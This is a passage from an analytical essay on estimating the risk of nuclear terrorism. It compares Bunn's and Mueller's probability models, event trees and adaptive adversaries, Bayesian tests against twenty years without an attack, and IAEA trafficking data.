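Michael Levi, who was a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *On Nuclear Terrorism* that only a broad defence with many layers can be effective. Most writers on the subject concentrated on locking up weapons and materials, but Levi wanted governments to plan this together with intelligence, police work, border security and other measures. Downes and Hobbs contrast his approach with those of Bunn and Mueller because he analyses the defences as one system instead of estimating the terrorists' chances one step at a time.

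In a talk at the Wilson Center, Levi recalled what the Irish Republican Army said after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984: "we only have to be lucky once". He argued that nuclear terrorists are in the opposite position, because they have to succeed at every stage of the plot, while defenders need to stop them only once. Mueller's argument starts from the same fact, but Levi uses it to design a defence rather than to calculate odds.

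He also thinks planners exaggerate the enemy. Worst-case thinking, in the words of the Times Higher Education review *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, makes the terrorist "ten feet tall". Governments then look for one perfect defence and neglect imperfect ones that could stop most real groups. The example of the competent groups supports him, since even a group with an 80 percent chance of passing each barrier would fail 86 times out of 87.

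But a layer helps only to the extent that it stops plots the others would miss. Suppose border checks and police informers would each stop half of all plots. If they work independently, a quarter of plots get past both. If both catch only the same clumsy groups, half get through, and the second layer adds nothing. If each catches exactly the plots that the other would miss, none get through. Multiplying one half by one half is therefore correct only in the first case. The useful number for a new layer is the conditional probability that it would stop a plot that gets past all the others.

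Levi's advice to prepare for a wide range of terrorist approaches makes sense because a defence built around one typical group may leave the same gap in every layer. But he gives no general way to measure how much the layers overlap, and he writes in *On Nuclear Terrorism* that experts still largely don't understand how effective the broader defences can be.

Others accept the need for layers but put more weight on securing weapons and material. A publication of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences says that a multilayer defence is "certainly needed", but argues that nuclear terrorism can be prevented if states keep tight control of their weapons, plutonium and HEU. Its reasoning is that every group, however skilled, needs the material, and the Academy thinks no terrorist group today could make its own.

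In the example with one competent group in ten, stopping every less competent group would leave the overall odds at one in 870, because those groups almost never succeed anyway. Lowering the competent groups' chance from 80 to 70 percent at each of the twenty barriers would cut their success about fourteenfold. To get the same reduction from a single barrier, such as the security of the uranium, governments would have to cut a competent group's chance of getting past it from 80 percent to under 6 percent. That may be realistic at a poorly guarded research reactor, where a government could remove the uranium, but is much harder to imagine at a long border.

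## Several routes, repeated attempts and opponents who adapt

If one site guards its uranium too well, a group can try another site or look for somebody selling uranium. A single chain of steps doesn't include these alternatives, so an analyst has to calculate the probability of each route separately and add up the results. Leaving out a route makes the danger look too small, which is the opposite of the error caused by leaving out a step.

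### Adding up the routes

Mueller's twenty barriers describe only one of Bunn's four routes to the material, theft with the help of insiders. That route accounts for 0.09 of the 0.20 probability that an attempt in Bunn's example gets the material. If Bunn had left out the other three routes, his ten-year risk would have been 14 percent instead of 29. That would be a serious error, but it is tiny compared with the difference between the two men's estimates.

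The omission could matter far more for Mueller, who dismissed the other routes without estimating their probabilities. His total is so small that any halfway plausible alternative would far exceed it. But if each of the others really is less likely to work than his odds of one in 3.5 billion, four routes together still come to less than one in 870 million, and omitting them makes little difference.

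The total also depends on how groups use their alternatives. Bunn gives each route a fixed share of attempts. He writes that terrorists will presumably choose the method they think most likely to work, yet in his example 70 percent of attempts use something other than insider theft, the route with the best odds. Keeping his success rates and changing only the way groups choose gives quite different answers:

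| How groups use the four routes | Chance of getting the material | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, as in Bunn's example | 0.20 | 29 percent |
| Always the route with the best odds | 0.30 | 41 percent |
| All four in turn, until one works | 0.57 | 65 percent |

The last row is probably too high, because it assumes that the routes are independent. Most material on the black market would come from thefts, so a country that stops thefts also reduces the market's supply. A group that fails on one route may also be under police surveillance when it tries the next.

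### The weakest site

A thief also has choices within a single route, since hundreds of buildings hold bomb material and stealing from one is enough. Bunn points out that thieves are more likely both to choose the weakest sites and to succeed there, so average security is the wrong input for the model.

Suppose that thieves would succeed 1 percent of the time at each of 95 sites and 40 percent of the time at each of five others. A thief who picks a site at random has about a 3 percent chance of success, but one who knows which sites are weak has a 40 percent chance. Making the 95 stronger sites perfectly secure would cut the average by about a third but leave the informed thief's chance at 40 percent. Raising the five weak sites to the standard of the rest would cut that thief's chance to 1 percent.

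Bunn illustrates the problem with a hypothetical graph of the world's nuclear sites by level of security. The graph has several humps because security rules differ by country. He adds two curves for the abilities of terrorist groups, one of which assumes stronger groups. An armed theft has a serious chance of success only where a curve overlaps a hump, and even the stronger groups mainly threaten two countries with weak security.

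The graph helps explain why the same fence may be adequate in one country and not in another. Bunn thinks Canada might face the threat shown by the weaker curve and Pakistan the stronger one or worse, so a site in Pakistan would need much better protection to be equally safe. Governments don't necessarily spend accordingly. After one theft in Russia, a military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better" than the stolen material. Governments that doubt the threat have little reason to pay for guards, and part of the danger to any country comes from thefts abroad, which its own spending can't prevent.

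The number of sites matters for the same reason. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of being badly guarded, the chance that at least one is badly guarded is 63 percent with 100 sites and 95 percent with 300.

Real thieves know less than a thief who always finds the weak site, but more than one who picks at random. According to Bunn, terrorist teams scouted Russian warhead storage sites in 2001, so some groups look before they choose. A group can see fences and guards from outside, but measures against dishonest employees are much harder to see until it has recruited an employee. A group planning an insider theft may therefore have to choose its site knowing little about those measures. Mueller allows for some of this selection, since the group in his scenario begins by finding a badly secured store.

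### When one attempt affects the next

Bunn's ten-year figure assumes that every attempt has the same 5.6 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier outcomes. With six attempts per decade, the ten-year risk is 29 percent. If terrorist groups learned from each failure and the chance rose by a quarter with each attempt, the ten-year risk would be 49 percent. If governments learned more than the terrorists and the chance fell by a fifth each time, it would be 19 percent.

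There is some evidence that terrorists learn. Downes and Hobbs quote a study by Michael Kenney, who drew on the war on drugs and found that terrorist groups adapt their practices "in response to information and feedback". Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former American intelligence officer, wrote in an article for Harvard's Belfer Center that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had learned "many practical lessons" about how hard it is to get a bomb. Such lessons can help a group with its next attempt or persuade it not to make one.

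Mueller argues that defenders would learn too, because a series of serious attempts would make policing more focused and effective. Governments can also destroy what a group has learned by killing or capturing the people who learned it. Bunn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2021 that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had lost their charismatic leaders and many other members. Allison asks in the subtitle of his 2018 article whether the world beat the odds or changed them.

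Repeated attempts can depend on one another even if nobody learns from earlier ones. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Wirz and Egger are right that no terrorist group can build a bomb, and that if they are wrong, each attempt has a 56 percent chance of success. The first attempt then has a 5.6 percent chance overall, as in Bunn's example. Six attempts have only a 10 percent chance of producing a detonation, and a thousand would have about the same chance, because every attempt fails if the task is impossible.

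A common cause usually raises the chance that one plot passes all its steps, but it lowers the chance that at least one of several plots succeeds, because the plots tend to fail together. Someone who corrects Mueller's product for shared competence but then treats a hundred attempts as independent has accounted for only the first effect.

### Should an analyst have to guess what terrorists will choose?

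Terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, can study the defences and change their plans. In 2008 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed a bioterrorism risk assessment by the Department of Homeland Security and objected to its use of event trees for this reason. The council's main complaint, quoted by Downes and Hobbs, was that the probabilities of an adversary's choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

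Downes and Hobbs apply the same objection to nuclear terrorism. To say how likely a group is to try the black market, an expert has to know the group's aims, its resources and what it thinks of the other routes. But someone who knew all that would already know most of what the model is supposed to work out. In Lugar's survey, for example, 75 percent of respondents named the black market as terrorists' most likely source of material. Downes and Hobbs call this figure meaningless as a description of terrorist behaviour, because nobody stated which groups or circumstances it referred to. That is too strong, since a respondent can sensibly average over the groups that might try. But the average becomes useless once governments do something that changes the groups' minds.

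Bunn's model fixes the share of attempts that use each route, so it doesn't account for terrorists switching when one route gets harder. Suppose governments make insider theft harder, so that its chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With fixed shares, an attempt's chance of getting the material falls from 0.20 to 0.155. If governments then stop insider theft completely, it falls to 0.11. But a group that always picks the best route would start with a chance of 0.30. After the first improvement, it would switch to outsider theft or the black market, where its chance is 0.20. Stopping insider theft completely would not lower that chance any further.

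Downes and Hobbs cite research by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings. But terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations instead, and these killed about as many civilians. An event tree for hijacking could have predicted the fall in hijackings correctly and still misled a government that wanted to save lives. Detectors at borders may have similar effects. The United States and Russia held a joint ceremony to open a radiation detection system at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, so smugglers would also have known to avoid that airport.

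The effect of substitution on the risk of a nuclear explosion depends on what the group switches to. A group that gives up on a nuclear bomb and uses ordinary explosives may still kill many people, but its switch reduces the probability that Bunn and Mueller were estimating. Moving to another site or border crossing while still pursuing a bomb doesn't reduce that probability.

Bunn warned that adversaries may respond to better security "not by giving up but by increasing their capabilities", for example by recruiting more people or buying better weapons. His formula does not calculate this response. Instead, he assumed 20 percent fewer attempts when he estimated that security upgrades would cut the ten-year risk to 14 percent. If groups tried as often as before, the risk would be 17 percent, and if they also concentrated on the best remaining route, it would be 23 percent.

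Downes and Hobbs also object that event trees put the steps in a fixed order, which real plots rarely follow. This objection is weaker. If a group needs both scientists and uranium, the chain rule gives the same answer whichever it seeks first, as long as the analyst conditions each step's probability on the steps before it. The order matters when the group can abandon a plan halfway and start another, which adds routes that a single chain leaves out.

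### The defence of event trees

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) answered the Research Council by defending event trees as one tool among several. They treat every probability as conditional on what the analyst currently knows, and see no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards or machines. An expert who puts the chance of an insider theft at 30 percent may already have considered that thieves will look for weak sites and change their plans. If so, the estimate reflects adaptation even though the tree has no branch for it.

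This works for estimating the risk under existing defences. It works much less well for predicting what a new defence would achieve, because the expert's 30 percent was a judgment about how terrorists respond to the existing ones. The expert would have to make a new estimate for every policy under consideration. This is a problem for Bunn, who wanted his model mainly for comparing policies.

Brown and Cox (2011) replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* with a series of invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the ranking is wrong whatever order the experts choose. In another, an attacker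 who doesn't know what will work tries whatever is at the top of the experts' ranking. The ranking is then right even if the experts chose the order at random.

Governments can avoid both problems by keeping the analysis secret. Brown and Cox therefore give an example in which the attacker never sees it. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Given these odds, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should spend everything on B.

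But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. Six times in ten it will, and the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which works 30 percent of the time. Defending only B now saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000). Dividing the defence saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The defender's original probabilities were accurate, but they led to the worse choice because the attacker acted on better information. If the attacker could only learn that B's chance was 40 or 80 percent, the attacker would choose B either way, and the simple analysis would be right.

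The defender in this example is safest when the attacker can't learn anything, because the attacker's chance of success is then only 60 percent. Brown and Cox mistakenly claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then does nothing if neither would work. There would be fewer attacks, but all of them would succeed, and the chance that at least one plan works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 percent.

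Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A more patient attacker makes fewer attempts, but each is more likely to succeed. Bunn's model has separate inputs for how often groups try and how often they succeed. An analyst who lowers the first because terrorists are cautious should therefore probably raise the second.

They also warn against relying on past success rates. In their example, elite and ordinary attackers have both used two kinds of attack:

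| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50 percent) | 10 of 11 (91 percent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 percent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 percent) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46 percent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 percent) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for either type of attacker, and A has the better overall record only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the bottom row will therefore think A is the greater weakness. If the defender strengthens defences against A and pushes everyone toward B, attackers will succeed about twice as often. The record of the nuclear black market could be misleading in the same way. If mostly amateurs have tried to sell there, we can learn little from their failures about how a professional would do.

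These examples undermine the advice that analysts draw from event trees more than they undermine the total risk estimates. In the two-plan example, ignoring the attacker's research lowers the estimated chance of a successful attack from 72 to 60 percent, a small difference compared with the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates. But it also leads the defender to protect the wrong things. Brown and Cox recommend that governments list the probabilities an attacker might plausibly act on, then choose the defence whose worst expected result is least bad.

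### A model that works out the smuggler's route

Downes and Hobbs name one notable exception to their criticism, a model of nuclear smuggling by David Morton, Feng Pan and Kevin Saeger. In its basic version, a smuggler knows where the government has installed radiation detectors and takes the path with the best chance of avoiding detection. The government places the detectors to make this best chance as low as possible. The model calculates what share of smugglers will use each crossing, so nobody has to estimate it.

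In an invented example, a smuggler can choose among three border crossings. Without detectors, the chance of getting through is 90 percent at the first, 80 percent at the second and 70 percent at the third. A detector lowers the chance at its crossing to 30 percent. If the first detector goes to the easiest crossing, the smuggler switches to the next easiest, and the chance of success falls only from 90 to 80 percent. A second detector, placed there, lowers it to 70 percent, and a third lowers it to 30 percent. An event tree that sends a third of smugglers to each crossing would show the first detector lowering the chance from 80 to 60 percent, which is twice the real reduction. It would also fail to show that the third detector reduces the chance by more than the first two combined.

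The analyst still has to estimate the chance of detection on every part of every path, with and without a detector, and the probability that a smuggler starts in one place and heads for another. The model also assumes that the smuggler wants above all to avoid detection. In a second version, the smuggler may know about only some of the detectors, but the analyst must specify which ones.

Other methods have the same difficulty. Game theory usually assumes that both sides know a good deal about each other's aims and options. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a newer method, *adversarial risk analysis*, that drops this assumption. The defender must instead assign probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and derive the attacker's likely choices from those. Estimating what al-Qaeda wants may be easier than estimating what share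 of its attempts will involve insiders, and the answer shouldn't change whenever a site improves its security. But it is still a guess, and Bunn had some reason to think that analysts knew too little to benefit from a more complex method.

### Having a bomb and using it

Most calculations barely account for the group's decision to use the bomb once it has one. Bunn includes the decision in his 0.7 probability for delivery and detonation, and Mueller's list of barriers omits it. In *Between acquisition and use*, McIntosh and Storey (2018) challenge what they call the acquisition-use presumption, the belief that a terrorist group with a nuclear weapon would inevitably try to detonate it.

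They give three reasons. A group with a bomb has more attractive options than setting it off, its internal politics make an attack unlikely, and an attack would increase the threats to the group. According to Global Security Review's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism in the Era of Great Power Competition*, the two authors later described four such options, which they called blackmail, opacity, latency and dormancy. These range from openly threatening to use the weapon to keeping its existence secret. In every case, a group that used the bomb would have to expect massive retaliation and might also lose the support of the people it lives among.

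A reply in the same journal, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), rejects all three arguments as unpersuasive. The reply has some support because use is being estimated for groups that already have a bomb, and a group that has spent years and a fortune on one, at great risk to its members, is more likely than most to want an explosion. Blackmail also requires governments to believe that the bomb exists and works, and detonating one would be the most convincing proof. Bunn raises the possibility that terrorists could claim after a first attack to have a second or third bomb, in which case blackmail would follow use instead of replacing it.

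Suppose McIntosh and Storey are right, Bunn's 0.7 covers delivery alone, and only half of the groups with a working bomb would use it. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 16 percent. For the decision to use the bomb to bring Bunn's chance per attempt down to one in a million by itself, only one in 56,000 groups with a working bomb could use it.

A bomb that a group keeps also remains dangerous. If the group had a 10 percent chance of using it each year, and nobody found it, the chance of an explosion within ten years would be 65 percent. That chance would depend partly on what governments did. In a crisis imagined in the Nautilus Institute's *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, a president must decide whether to kill a group's leaders without knowing whether they want to attack, bargain or deter. Killing them could cause the catastrophe the president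 is trying to prevent.

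## Testing the estimates against sparse evidence

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since Bunn published his model. If the risk had been 3.4 percent a year, as he estimated, the chance of no attack in twenty years would have been 0.966^20, or about one half, so the lack of an attack would not be surprising even if his estimate were correct.

How much this should lower confidence in the estimate depends on the alternative. Suppose that in 2006 someone gave even odds to two possibilities, that Bunn's figure was right and that the risk was negligible. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 500 would have the risk Bunn estimated, and about 250 of those would pass twenty years without an attack. All 500 worlds with a negligible risk would also pass without one. Bunn's figure is therefore right in about 250 of the 750 worlds without an attack, so the probability that it is right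 falls from one half to about one third. Bayes' theorem is the general rule for revising probabilities in this way.

Other figures do better or worse on the same test:

| Annual risk | Chance of 20 quiet years | Probability that the figure is right, starting from even odds against a negligible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent (Garwin's upper figure) | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent (Garwin's lower figure) | 12 percent | 11 percent |
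| 3.4 percent (Bunn, 2006) | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.08 percent (Bunn's optimistic example, 2015) | 98 percent | 50 percent |

Twenty years without an attack nearly rule out a constant risk of 20 percent a year. Under Bunn's estimate, the chance of such a record is about even, and it would take 85 years in all without an attack to bring that chance down to 5 percent. The record is also little support for Mueller's estimate. A risk of one in a thousand a year would produce twenty years without an attack 98 percent of the time, so the absence of attacks is no reason to prefer one in a billion to one in a thousand. The years before 2006 add little to the test of Bunn's estimate, because he knew they had passed without an attack when he chose his inputs.

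### A risk that may have changed

The calculation assumes that the risk stayed the same for twenty years, but governments did a good deal to reduce it, as Bunn's article urged. By Allison's count, the number of countries with material usable in nuclear weapons fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 by 2016. Since 2004, operators had shut down more than fifty civilian research reactors or switched them from HEU to fuel useless for weapons. Ukraine had enough material for fifteen bombs in 2010 and announced in 2012 that all of it was gone, two years before armed groups seized government buildings there. The United States and its allies also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders.

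If these efforts achieved what Bunn hoped for in his site-security example, and the risk was about 1.5 percent a year from the start, the chance of twenty years without a detonation would be 74 percent. Someone who began with even odds that Bunn was right about both the original risk and the effect of the policies would still think, after those twenty years, that there was a 43 percent chance he was right. But a defender of almost any estimate can credit a period without detonations to good policy, and we can't tell from the record of detonations alone whether that is true.

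Other changes probably raised the risk. Allison lists the collapse of US-Russian cooperation on nuclear security after 2014, North Korea's growing stockpile and Pakistan's development of small battlefield weapons. The opportunity for theft also remains. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the beginning of 2025. By Bunn's reasoning, the tonnage matters much less than the security of the worst-guarded sites, which is harder to measure.

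### Testing the earlier steps

A detonation is the last and rarest event in the chain. Bunn's inputs also predict how often the earlier ones should happen:

| Event | Expected number in 20 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes a serious attempt | 12 | less than 1 in a million |
| A group gets the material | 2.4 | 7 percent |
| A group builds a working device | 0.96 | 37 percent |
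| A group detonates a device | 0.67 | 50 percent |

There is no public evidence that any group has obtained enough material for a bomb since 2006. Bunn's inputs imply only a 7 percent chance that no group would have done so, or 8 percent if the number of attempts can vary around twelve. If none has, someone who started from even odds would now give those inputs about a 6 percent chance of being right, instead of one in three.

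This sharper test works only if outsiders would have learned of a successful purchase or theft. A group that bought uranium and then failed to build a bomb has good reason to keep quiet, and so does one that is still working on it. If half of such cases would have come to light by now, the chance of seeing neither an explosion nor a successful purchase or theft is 19 percent. If none would have, the chance is 50 percent, and the test is no better than counting explosions.

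Attempts are easier to notice than successes, because some of them end in arrests. Bunn's inputs implied about nine attempts in the fifteen years before 2006, and he knew of three to six. If outsiders have learned of the same share since then, they should know of four to eight new ones. The three candidates are weak. The raid on Pelindaba in 2007 may have had nothing to do with uranium, and it is unclear whom the Sudanese buyer in the Moldovan case represented. Allison adds that Islamic State agents involved in attacks in 2015 had surveillance footage of a Belgian nuclear research facility, which he calls only "suggestive". If all three were real attempts, the count is just below the low end of the expected range. If none was, the chance of seeing no attempts when four were expected is about 2 percent. But some evidence of al-Qaeda's early efforts came from a defector and a computer, so attempts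 can take years to surface and the recent count may grow.

The evidence suggests that Bunn's inputs were too high for these twenty years, but it doesn't show which one was wrong because it limits only the product of the number of attempts and the chance of success. If groups made twelve attempts and all failed to get the material, their chance of success was probably well below 20 percent. If they made only three, all three would fail about half the time even at 20 percent, so the record would barely test Bunn's success rate.

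Mueller's estimate for getting the material fits the record better. With a one in two chance of passing each of the five barriers at this step, one attempt in 32 succeeds, and twelve attempts would all fail 68 percent of the time. If there were twelve attempts and no hidden successes, that result is ten times as likely under his figure as under Bunn's. Yet putting one in 32 into Bunn's model lowers the annual risk only to about 0.5 percent. The two men disagree most about building the bomb, and that step is untested because no group is known to have had enough material to try.

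### What the seizures show

The best public record of stolen material is the Incident and Trafficking Database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), countries reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025. Most had nothing to do with bombs, since only about 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind. Many of the rest concerned lost or stolen industrial and medical sources, or contaminated scrap metal. The IAEA classes 359 incidents as confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use, and Nuclear Engineering International reports a further 1,120 in which the intent is unclear.

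Yearly totals of reported incidents are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear terrorism. Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but Nuclear Engineering International attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. Only three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 likely involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

For nuclear terrorism, the useful number is much smaller. The IAEA (2019) lists twelve trafficking incidents with HEU and two with plutonium from 1993 to 2018. The IAEA (2017) gave the same counts for the period to 2016, so the next two years added none. An earlier IAEA summary counted sixteen such incidents by the end of 2005. The later total is lower probably because the agency has since moved cases with too little information about intent into a separate class. That class contains three incidents with HEU and one with plutonium,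 which would bring the total to eighteen. The IAEA warns against comparing figures across the change, but judging by these figures, most known cases appear to have happened before Bunn wrote, and few since.

Most of the seizures involved grams. Physics Today reports that the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994. This could mean that better security has reduced theft, especially since police and border agencies now have more radiation detectors. It could also mean that the remaining thieves were more careful. The IAEA says that a few trafficking cases in the past decade looked better organised than the rest, and that some seized material seemed to be a sample from a larger stock.

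The database can't be used to test Bunn's estimate that an attempted purchase has a 20 percent chance of success, because police record only the deals they interrupt. Every seizure would be a failed purchase whether half of all buyers succeeded or none did. The IAEA does not know how many sales have gone through. Reporting is also voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025.

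Finished weapons offer a more informative test, because governments count them. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, US defense secretary Dick Cheney said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their arsenal, as many as 250 weapons could escape. Allison reports that 25 years later nobody had discovered a loose one. If weapons went missing independently and every loss came to light, finding no losses among 25,000 weapons would make a loss rate above one in 8,000 very unlikely. Neither condition holds exactly, since a corrupt commander could lose many weapons at once and conceal it. But Cheney's 1 percent, which probably seemed cautious at the time, now looks much too high.

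### Is nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk"?

Downes and Hobbs think there is too little evidence for any of these estimates to mean much. They use the geographer John Adams's three categories of risk. People perceive some risks directly, such as a hot stove, and others through science, such as cholera, whose spread became clear when doctors collected data on who fell ill. The rest are virtual risks, about which so little is known that experts' estimates mostly reflect what they already believed.

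When a good analyst can't count past cases, they form a degree of belief by comparing the new event with similar events whose frequencies are known. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who wrote an influential paper on defining risk, called this collection of comparisons a "bureau of standards". Analysts can find plenty of comparisons for a disease or an ordinary terrorist attack. Downes and Hobbs argue that there are almost none for a nuclear attack, and that no amount of skill can make up for that. They call the distance between the available comparisons and the event itself the knowledge gap.

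Downes and Hobbs use Bunn's black-market figures as an example. His evidence that terrorists often try to buy material came from two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, and neither succeeded. This criticism is fair, but they misread one of the figures. They take 30 percent as the yearly likelihood that a group tries the black market, when it is the share of attempts that use the black market. Bunn's example implies about one attempted purchase every five or six years.

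Their typical virtual risk is an invasion by hostile aliens, a comparison that exaggerates how little is known about nuclear terrorism. Nobody has ever observed an alien, but analysts of nuclear terrorism have data on thefts, seizures and smuggling rates, and they know of at least two groups that tried to get a bomb. They know much less about building a bomb, for which there are no cases, than about the number of attempts. The uncertainty about building a bomb carries over to any estimate of the whole risk, but that is more a reason to say which step is uncertain than to give up on numbers at every step.

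A second reply is that governments can't avoid the question. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper mainly about AI, argues that people must work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. Its example is the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on.

Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of a nuclear attack. If an attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn estimates, the programme pays for itself when the annual risk is above one in 2,000. A government that rejects it as a waste of money is acting as if the risk were lower. The programme would pay for itself under both of Bunn's 2015 examples, though only barely under the optimistic one. With Mueller's figure of a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, it would do so only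 if terrorists made more than 500 attempts a year.

This shows that a decision needs a judgment about the risk, but not that anyone can make that judgment well. The decision also requires much less precision than the published estimates suggest, since the government only has to judge whether the risk is above or below one in 2,000. Downes and Hobbs could accept all of this. They would keep models, which they think can organise an argument and show where experts disagree. They recommend that groups of experts work through a model together, and that researchers then study the steps on which the experts differ most.

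### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate is also a poor guide to the risk if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is far larger than the estimate itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if that argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. This goes beyond model uncertainty, since the arithmetic can be wrong even when the model is right.

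The full probability has two parts:

P(attack) = P(argument sound) × P(attack given sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(attack given flawed).

Mueller estimates that an attempt has a one in 3.5 billion chance of success. If there is a 1 percent chance that his argument is flawed, and an attempt would then have a 1 percent chance of success, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, to the overall probability. The possibility that his argument is sound adds only about one in 3.5 billion, so the total is still about one in 10,000. Mueller's calculation contributes less than three parts in a million of that total, which would be practically the same if he had arrived at one in a trillion.

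With the same 1 percent risk if his reasoning is wrong, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 35 million to add no more to the total than his own estimate of one in 3.5 billion. Nobody can be that confident in an argument about guards, smugglers and scientists. Even simple arithmetic goes wrong more often than that, as it did in Bunn's counterterrorism example.

Physicists have met the same objection. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The paper argues that such a number is not robust, because the number is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Ord and colleagues also use the collider as their test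 case. The objection is that nobody should be as certain of the collider's safety as 10^−40 suggests, which doesn't imply that the collider is dangerous.

The method has an obvious weakness, which is that someone has to supply the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, 1 percent was simply an assumption, and it determines the result:

| Chance that Mueller's argument is flawed | Chance of success per attempt if it is | Total |
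|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 in a million |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | 5.6 percent (Bunn's figure) | 1 in 180 |
| 50 percent | 5.6 percent | 1 in 36 |

The table shows that someone who takes Bunn's estimate at all seriously can't also believe that the odds are one in billions. It can't show that the risk is large. Mueller could reasonably object that a flaw in his argument would not make Bunn right. If he had overlooked one route or overestimated a few barriers, the true odds might still be one in a million.

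Doubt affects Bunn's figure much less. If there is an even chance that his model is worthless and the true risk is zero, his estimate halves from 5.6 percent to 2.8 percent. Doubt lowers a moderate estimate only in proportion to its size, but it can raise a tiny estimate by a factor of thousands. A reader who is undecided and averages the two men's estimates will therefore end up close to Bunn's.

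### Why the average exceeds the middle estimate

The same lopsidedness appears when an analyst is unsure of the numbers in a calculation. Suppose the best guess for a risk is one in 1,000, but one in 100 and one in 10,000 are equally likely. The median, or middle value, is one in 1,000. The mean, or average, is higher, at about one in 270, because a tenfold error upward adds 0.009 to the risk, while a tenfold error downward subtracts only 0.0009.

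The mean is the right figure to use for a single event. If an analyst faced 30,000 such risks, a third at each level, about 111 of the events would happen, but multiplying the median by 30,000 gives only 30.

Multiplying many uncertain factors widens the difference between the mean and the typical result. Suppose that terrorists' chance of getting past each of Mueller's twenty barriers is either 25 or 75 percent, and the analyst considers both equally likely. The mean for each barrier is 50 percent. If the uncertainties are independent, the mean of the product is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. But in the typical case ten barriers are hard (25 percent) and ten are easy (75 percent), and the product is about one in 19 million. The mean is about eighteen times larger because of the relatively few combinations in which most barriers are easy.

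An analyst can therefore safely multiply the step probabilities if each is a mean and the uncertainties about them are independent. Multiplying typical values instead gives a typical product, which understates the risk. Mueller does not say whether his one in three is a mean or a typical value. Means are enough for Bunn's calculation because, as he notes, the chance that an attempt succeeds is directly proportional to each of his main probabilities.

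Uncertainties about different steps are rarely independent, though, because a common cause such as a group's competence affects many steps. In the extreme case, either every one of the twenty steps has a 75 percent chance of success or every one has a 25 percent chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The mean probability of completing all twenty is then one in 630, even though the mean for each step is still 50 percent.

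Bunn's two 2015 examples give ten-year risks of 27 percent and 0.78 percent. For someone who finds them equally believable, the probability of an attack is their average, 14 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic example. Their geometric midpoint, 4.6 percent, would understate that probability. A decade without an attack would lower the estimate for the next decade only to about 12 percent.

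### The National Academies' study

The US Congress asked for an independent study of how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the results in two parts. The first, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no probability of attack in any of its eleven conclusions. It found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about both dangers and could not establish whether the overall risks were rising or falling.

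On several disputed points, the committee stood between Bunn and Downes and Hobbs. It accepted that analysts often have only experts' judgments to rely on for parts of the problem, but wanted them to disclose where those judgments came from and what biases they might contain. It thought risk analysis could help with many specific questions even when the total risk remained very uncertain. It also stressed that the routes to an attack involve many interdependent factors, which a calculation that gives every barrier the same chance does not account for.

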